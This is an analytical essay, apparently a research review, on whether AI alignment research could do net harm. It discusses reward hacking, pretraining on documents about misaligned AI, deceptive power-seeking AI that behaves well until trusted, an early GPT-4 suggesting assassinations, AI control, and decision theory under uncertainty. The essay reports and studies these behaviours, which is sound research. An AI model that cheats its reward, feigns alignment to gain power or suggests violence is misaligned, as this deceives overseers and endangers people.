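This is probably because permission changes what the model learns from its reward. Suppose a teacher bans notes in an exam but gives the best marks to pupils who use them anyway. The pupils learn that breaking rules is rewarded, and some will break rules elsewhere too. If the teacher allows notes, the pupils use them just as much, but without breaking a rule. On this reasoning, telling a model not to cheat can backfire if the training score still rewards cheating. Fixing the scoring would be better, but the developer has to find the flaw first.

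Tice and colleagues count inoculation prompting among the best available defences against emergent misalignment. Researchers found and reduced the original failure in a laboratory, so it isn't evidence that safety training has done net harm in the world. But it does show that such harm would be easy to miss, because a model's programming score rises while it learns to cheat. Developers get quick feedback about the wider damage only if they test for misbehaviour unrelated to programming.

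### Documents about misaligned AI

Alignment researchers write a great deal about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and developers train new models on internet text that includes some of this writing. If models learn from it that an AI is likely to behave this way, the writing could help create the hazards it describes.

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The models differed in what their training data said about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about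 1 percent of the total. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehaved, and the other's described systems that faced similar temptations and behaved well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. For example, a model designing its own successor could make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the model's own aims. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with more than 2,700 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the models had learned something general.

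| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI had a modest effect, raising misaligned choices by 6 percentage points in the situations they described and having no effect elsewhere. With two options, a model that picks at random chooses the misaligned one half the time, so a score of 51 percent may reflect random choice more than a preference for misaligned options. The researchers could also afford only one training run for each model. They checked their results by varying the wording of the questions, but some of the 6 points could still have come from chance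 differences between runs.

The experiment also used far more text about misaligned AI than any research field is likely to produce. One percent of this training set is about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of 40,000 books. If that much text adds 6 points in the situations it describes, the papers that alignment researchers publish probably add much less.

Removing the discussion of AI had a larger effect, of 14 and 18 points, which is better evidence that existing writing does some harm. But the filter flagged 9.3 percent of the training text, including science fiction and general news about AI, so an unknown part of the effect comes from alignment research. The filtered model was also trained on almost no text about AI in high-stakes situations, so it may have taken the misaligned action less often because it had less information about what the action would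 achieve, not because it was better aligned.

### Whether later training outweighs the documents

Tice and colleagues tested the common objection that what a model reads in the first stage of training matters little because later training outweighs it. They gave all four models the same later training, on about 2 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

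The reply was right about the harmful documents. After the later training, the model first trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one first trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model with a clearer concept of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. If so, writing about misaligned AI could do some good. But when the researchers added such documents only late in the first stage, some of the increase in misalignment remained after the later training.

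Later training did not erase the effect of the helpful documents. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. So early training data can have a lasting effect, although the bad influence that people worry about mostly did not last.

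The later training also made one model slightly worse. Without the added instruction, the model that had read about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices about 13 percent of the time, up from 9 percent before the training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples, which mostly taught models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. A developer who measured only refusals would have missed the increase.

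It is hard to say how these results carry over to the largest models. Leading companies use more extensive later training than the researchers did, which supports the reply. But Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of early training grows with model size and the amount of data, which counts against it. Choosing between two answers also differs greatly from misbehaving over hours of real work. The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment either, so good documents in early training can't replace careful later training.

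The study therefore shows a local effect in small models but does not show harm in the world. Nobody can withdraw a published warning after thousands of people have copied it, but developers choose their models' training data, so the effect on future models is reversible. They can also counter it with relatively few helpful documents. Adding these only in the last 1 percent of the first stage of training took about a tenth as many and left misaligned choices at 15 percent after later training, compared with 13 percent when the documents appeared throughout. The drawback was a loss of 2 to 4 points on ordinary tests of ability, which might deter a company in close competition with its rivals.

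## Whether the historical record applies to alignment portfolios

A critic of alignment research could turn the older cases into an argument:

1. Interventions with one or more of the five features backfire more often than similar interventions without them.
2. Alignment research portfolios contain projects with these features.
3. The features lead to harm in AI development in much the same way as in aid, conservation, drug policy and biosecurity.
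4. So these portfolios have a raised chance of doing net harm.

As with the older interventions, the raised chance could still be small if few alignment projects do net harm in the first place.

### Which projects have which features

There is moderate evidence that two of the features, worse replacement and reason to resist, predict backfire, and weak or very weak evidence that the other three do. It therefore matters which of the five alignment projects have.

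| Project type | Worse replacement | Reason to resist | Unmeasured harm | Irreversible step | Hazard creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Disputed: misbehaviour may become harder to see | Absent: developers want the results | Present: a model's score can rise while it learns to cheat | Present: nobody can recall a published method | Disputed: RLHF may have sped up AI |
| Interpretability | Absent: it mostly observes models | Absent: developers want the results | Disputed: an explanation may miss part of what a model does | Present: nobody can recall a published finding | Disputed: engineers may use it to build stronger models |
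| Evaluations | Disputed: models may learn to behave well only in tests | Disputed: developers may weaken a test that could delay a release | Present: good behaviour in tests may not carry over | Absent: testers can stop, as AISI did | Present: models attacked outsiders during tests |
| Theory | Absent: it removes nothing | Absent: few people lose by it | Disputed: someone may use an idea to build stronger systems | Present: nobody can recall a published idea | Disputed: models may learn from writing about misaligned AI |
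| Field-building | Absent: it removes nothing | Disputed: campaigns can create opponents | Disputed: recruits may later work on making AI more capable | Disputed: grants can stop, but people keep their skills | Disputed: worry about AI risk helped to found leading AI companies |

In six of the 25 entries, the feature is clearly present. All six involve unmeasured harm, an irreversible step or hazard creation, which are the features with the weakest evidence. Neither of the two better-supported features is clearly present in any type of project. The irreversible steps are also less alarming than they look, since publishing any scientific paper is irreversible in the same sense.

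Researchers could see many of these dangers in advance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper on training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, warned that people could use such methods for censorship or oppression, that its findings might make AI more capable, and that progress might become an excuse for carelessness. These warnings meet one requirement for a predictor, since they were available before any harm. But careful researchers attach similar warnings to a lot of harmless work.

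### Whether the mechanisms carry over

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four ways alignment work could increase large-scale risks from AI. Such work may advance AI's capabilities more than its safeguards, which is a form of hazard creation, or give people a false sense of security, which is a form of unmeasured harm. The other two ways, a "dangerous valley" and a "bad principal", don't closely match any of the five features.

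The dangerous valley arises because a developer suffers only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 units to its developer and 30 to society as a whole, including the developer. An accident would do 1,000 units of harm to society, 100 of them to the developer.

| Chance of an accident | Expected result for the developer | Expected result for society | Does the developer release the model? |
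|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 − 20 = −10 | 30 − 200 = −170 | No |
| 5% | 10 − 5 = +5 | 30 − 50 = −20 | Yes |
| 1% | 10 − 1 = +9 | 30 − 10 = +20 | Yes |

Research that cuts the risk from 20 to 5 percent does net harm here, because the developer then releases a model it would otherwise have withheld. Research that cuts the risk to 1 percent does good. A funder who got worried and stopped funding the work halfway would leave society with the worst result. Guest and colleagues would rather let regulators block releases that carry more risk than society accepts, which prevents partial progress from doing harm without stopping the research.

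The bad principal problem is that a model that reliably obeys its owner is more dangerous if the owner is malicious. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that governments could use alignment methods for censorship. They still oppose halting the research, partly because criminals can do more damage with models that lack safeguards and mistakes will matter more as systems become more autonomous. Making a model obey its users can be dangerous too. Guest and colleagues recount that a tester posed as an anti-AI radical to an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. The model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them.

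The five features were drawn from other fields, so a portfolio could score well on all of them and still do harm in one of these two ways. Some harms may also not show up in any single model. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an argument that AI systems that are individually safe can still undermine institutions when many people use them.

### Quick experiments and an outcome that may happen once

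Alignment researchers have one large advantage over the planners in the older cases. They can train several copies of a model that differ in one respect and compare them, as Tice and colleagues did with documents about misaligned AI. Nobody could make that kind of comparison before releasing the toads in Queensland. If a training method makes models worse in a way that tests can detect, researchers may find out within weeks and drop it.

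But the outcome that matters most, whether people keep control of very powerful AI, may be decided only once. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, described the difficulty in an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. A power-seeking AI system might do best by being helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Experiments on such a system would look reassuring until nobody could correct the mistake. This is a reason to study how models reach their answers as well as what they answer. Anthropic justifies its interpretability work in much the same way, arguing that harmless outputs don't establish that a model produced them for the right reason.

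The counterfactual also differs. If the Queensland scientists had left the toads in Hawaii, growers would have faced the same beetle problem as before, whereas if alignment researchers stopped work, companies would keep building stronger AI systems. Karnofsky expects that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies and capabilities work, progress would slow only slightly, because others would take the money and much of the talent. He thinks the result would be worse overall. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since he works for an AI company that his wife co-founded. His argument is about who builds AI, so a critic could accept it and still want alignment researchers to work on something else.

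The mechanisms apply only partly to alignment research. False reassurance and hazard creation have already occurred in AI testing. Faster feedback should make some harms easier to correct, but the historical record contains no cases of the harm people fear most.

### One project and the whole portfolio

Even if some projects have a raised chance of doing harm, the portfolio that contains them may not. Suppose each project has a 51 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 49 percent chance of doing one unit of harm.

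| Portfolio | Chance that the total is positive |
|---|---|
| 1 project | 51% |
| 100 independent projects | 54% (plus an 8% chance of an exact tie) |
| 10,000 independent projects | 98% |
| 10,000 projects with a correlation of 0.01 between any two | 58% |

If projects' errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and a large portfolio of slightly promising projects is very likely to do good. But even a tiny correlation between the errors leaves 10,000 projects with odds not much better than those of 100 independent ones. Alignment researchers read the same papers, test the same few companies' models and often depend on the same funders. If many of them wrongly assume that a model which behaves well today will behave well when it is far more powerful, their projects will fail together.

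Some projects may instead offset one another. Work that helps people control AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power, so a funder might pair it with work on preventing that. (The table also assumes that all gains and losses are the same size. With a heavy left tail, one very harmful project could still outweigh the rest.)

### Karnofsky's odds

Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky in an interview whether someone choosing an AI safety project could be 60 percent confident of doing good, or only 51 percent. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky replied, though he put the chance slightly above one half. He said even alignment research could backfire if people adopted a method that failed in place of one that would have worked. He agreed that doubling all the work in the field would probably have better odds than a single project.

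Karnofsky still thinks the work is worth doing, because so much is at stake. Suppose a project will make the world either 10,000 units better or 10,000 units worse, while spending the same money on bed nets would certainly do 100 units of good. If the project has a 51 percent chance of helping, its expected value is 0.51 × 10,000 − 0.49 × 10,000 = +200, twice that of the bed nets. At 49.5 percent, it is −100. The choice depends on a difference of 1.5 percentage points, and nobody can estimate the odds that precisely. Karnofsky partly accepts this objection. He considers AI probably the most important thing to work on, but he doesn't think it is orders of magnitude better than other causes, largely because it is so uncertain whether the work will help or harm.

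### Simple and complex cluelessness

Bed nets have uncertain long-run effects too. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about such effects. Suppose helping an old lady across the road delays her, you and the people you both meet by a few seconds, and those delays eventually change which children are conceived. One of those children might become a murderous dictator, but you might equally have caused the dictator's birth by walking past her. You have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation and you should help her. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is no obstacle to acting.

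Complex cluelessness is harder to escape. It arises when there are real reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects would tend to be much better than another's, real reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. For example, saving children from malaria changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments lack the symmetry of the two stories about the dictator, so we can't assume that they cancel.

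Alignment research fits the second description. The argument that it prevents disasters and the argument that it speeds up AI rely on different kinds of evidence, and neither is the reverse of the other.

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should use a set of probabilities instead of one. If every figure from 49.5 to 51 percent is equally reasonable, the project above is worth anything from −100 to +200, and the bed nets are worth 100 (leaving out their own long-run effects). A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate, so a donor may choose either. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any reasonable estimate, so it permits neither. That may be why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

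### DiGiovanni's claim and the replies

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni goes further. In *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about how AI safety work could backfire, he doubts that anyone can weigh its upsides against its downsides without "making an arbitrary call". A fuller version of the argument appears in another piece called *Cluelessness*, in which DiGiovanni (2026) defends three premises:

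- To prefer one act for the sake of everyone it might ever affect, we need grounds to think that an ideal reasoner would give it the higher expected value.
- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such grounds.
- Our understanding of the consequences of any act is that coarse, partly because many important possibilities have never occurred to us.

So nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds. Other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still count.

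*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) uses AI control as its worked example. AI control is research on limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. DiGiovanni supposes that such work could change the chance of a lasting AI takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. He says he made these numbers up, and that this is the point, because no evidence justifies a narrower range. He would regard taking the midpoint, a reduction of half a point, as arbitrary. Even if control work did prevent a takeover, the resulting future isn't certain to be better, since malevolent people might end up in charge of it.

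An obvious reply is that people have to choose something, but DiGiovanni answers that having to choose isn't a reason to prefer either option. A better reply is that people make good decisions every day without knowing all the consequences. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) objects that there is no clear line between problems we understand well enough to trust a best guess and those where we must suspend judgment. DiGiovanni would draw the line where the answer starts to depend on arbitrary choices about missing details. This test is reasonable, but people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary, so it leaves much of the dispute unresolved.

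A forum for effective altruists held a competition for critiques of the argument in August 2026 and received 76 essays. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, one prizewinner, Magnus Vinding, argued that preferences should come in degrees. DiGiovanni's rule treats two acts as incomparable even if 999 reasonable estimates favour one of them and a single estimate favours the other. One of the essay's formulas is:

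degree of preference = (difference between the midpoints of the two ranges) ÷ (sum of their half-widths)

In the AI control example, if we count only the chance of takeover, the benefit of control research ranges from −1 to +2 points, and doing nothing is worth 0. The degree of preference for control research is the midpoint of that range divided by half its width, which is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33. A degree of 1 would mean that the ranges no longer overlap. One judge objected that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy, which would make the degree fuzzy too.

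Another winning essay defended a version of "bracketing", setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding on the rest. This would tend to favour causes with clearer near-term benefits. A third essay proposed ruling out any act that no reasonable estimate shows to be best, which would eliminate some bad projects but not rank the others. The three judges said none of the entries had significantly changed their minds, though one of them was DiGiovanni himself. The largest prize, of up to $50,000, is still unclaimed.

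If DiGiovanni's argument is sound, it applies equally to alignment research, bed nets, a pause in AI development and the closure of every alignment laboratory. Someone who accepts it cannot say whether alignment research does net good or net harm in the long run, so the argument gives critics of that research no particular support.

### Near-term sign and long-run value

The record of backfires covers outcomes such as deaths, crimes and lost species, mostly over years or decades. A feature that predicts those outcomes may not predict effects over centuries. Wiblin suggested a 60 percent chance that alignment work will look beneficial in 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky agreed that such odds are more reasonable over a narrower scope. Karnofsky thinks even bed nets are about as likely to do net harm as net good when the effects on all future generations are counted.

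In AI, an intervention's near-term and long-run effects could easily differ in sign. Helen Toner, quoted in *Quotes*, points out that a small number of AI companies may be easier to coordinate and regulate, but very powerful small groups have usually been bad for everyone else. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of losing control of AI by a tenth but adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a lasting human dictatorship that would be just as bad. The policy does more good than harm only if the original chance of losing control is above 10 percent. Wiblin observes that well-informed people put that chance anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

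The five features are therefore most useful for questions that will be answered in the next few years, such as whether a test will give false reassurance or a method will make models more capable. The answers matter to anyone who cares about people alive today, whatever happens later.

### Precautions for a funder

Some precautions take so little effort that they make sense even if the chance of harm is small. One is for a funder to state in advance what would count as failure, which nobody had done when the polio vaccine switch began to go wrong. A funder of a new safety test, for example, could state that the grant will end if outside testers find, within a year, three serious problems that the test missed.

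Researchers can also release a risky finding in stages. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. But then fewer people can check the work or use it. The first stage also has to include people likely to have problems with the method, or a good result will prove little.

Funders can pay to track side effects, for example by measuring a model's abilities before and after applying a training method, or by finding out where a training programme's recruits work five years later. Guest and colleagues advise public funders to favour projects that reduce large-scale risks a lot relative to how much they increase models' usefulness, since companies already have a strong incentive to make their models more useful.

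Finally, a funder can ask critics to review a project before it starts. Guest and colleagues recommend asking outside experts how far a project would reduce risks, how far it might increase them, and whether anything could limit the increase. The review could cost more than it is worth for a small theory grant, but its cost is minor for a large programme.

### The unilateralist's curse

Review by others is most valuable when any one of many people could go ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-meaning people will then act too often, because the person who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and it took only one, Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

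In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. With four people acting independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent.

The unilateralist's curse could apply to publishing a safety method that also makes AI more capable, or to founding another AI company. A treaty that every major country must sign carries the opposite risk, because the most pessimistic country can block a good agreement. For the same reason, a funder who gives every critic a veto will turn down too many good projects.

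The curse also weakens if people allow for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers people who realise that their own choice matters only if everyone else has held back, perhaps for good reasons. Suppose an action is harmful, and 15 people each have a 75 percent chance of judging that correctly. If they all follow their own judgment, someone will almost certainly act. If those who favour the action go ahead only about 15 percent of the time, which is the best response in that model, the chance that someone acts falls to about 43 percent. If they vote and follow the majority, the chance is about 2 percent.

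*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support a general rule of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. Lone dissenters have often been right, and deferring to the majority in 1935 would have meant releasing cane toads in Australia. Voting also helps much less if the voters make the same mistake, as people in a small research field may.

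A funder who hears that several others have turned down a project should therefore find out why. The refusals are good evidence against the project if the other funders independently judged it dangerous, but no evidence if they had run out of money.
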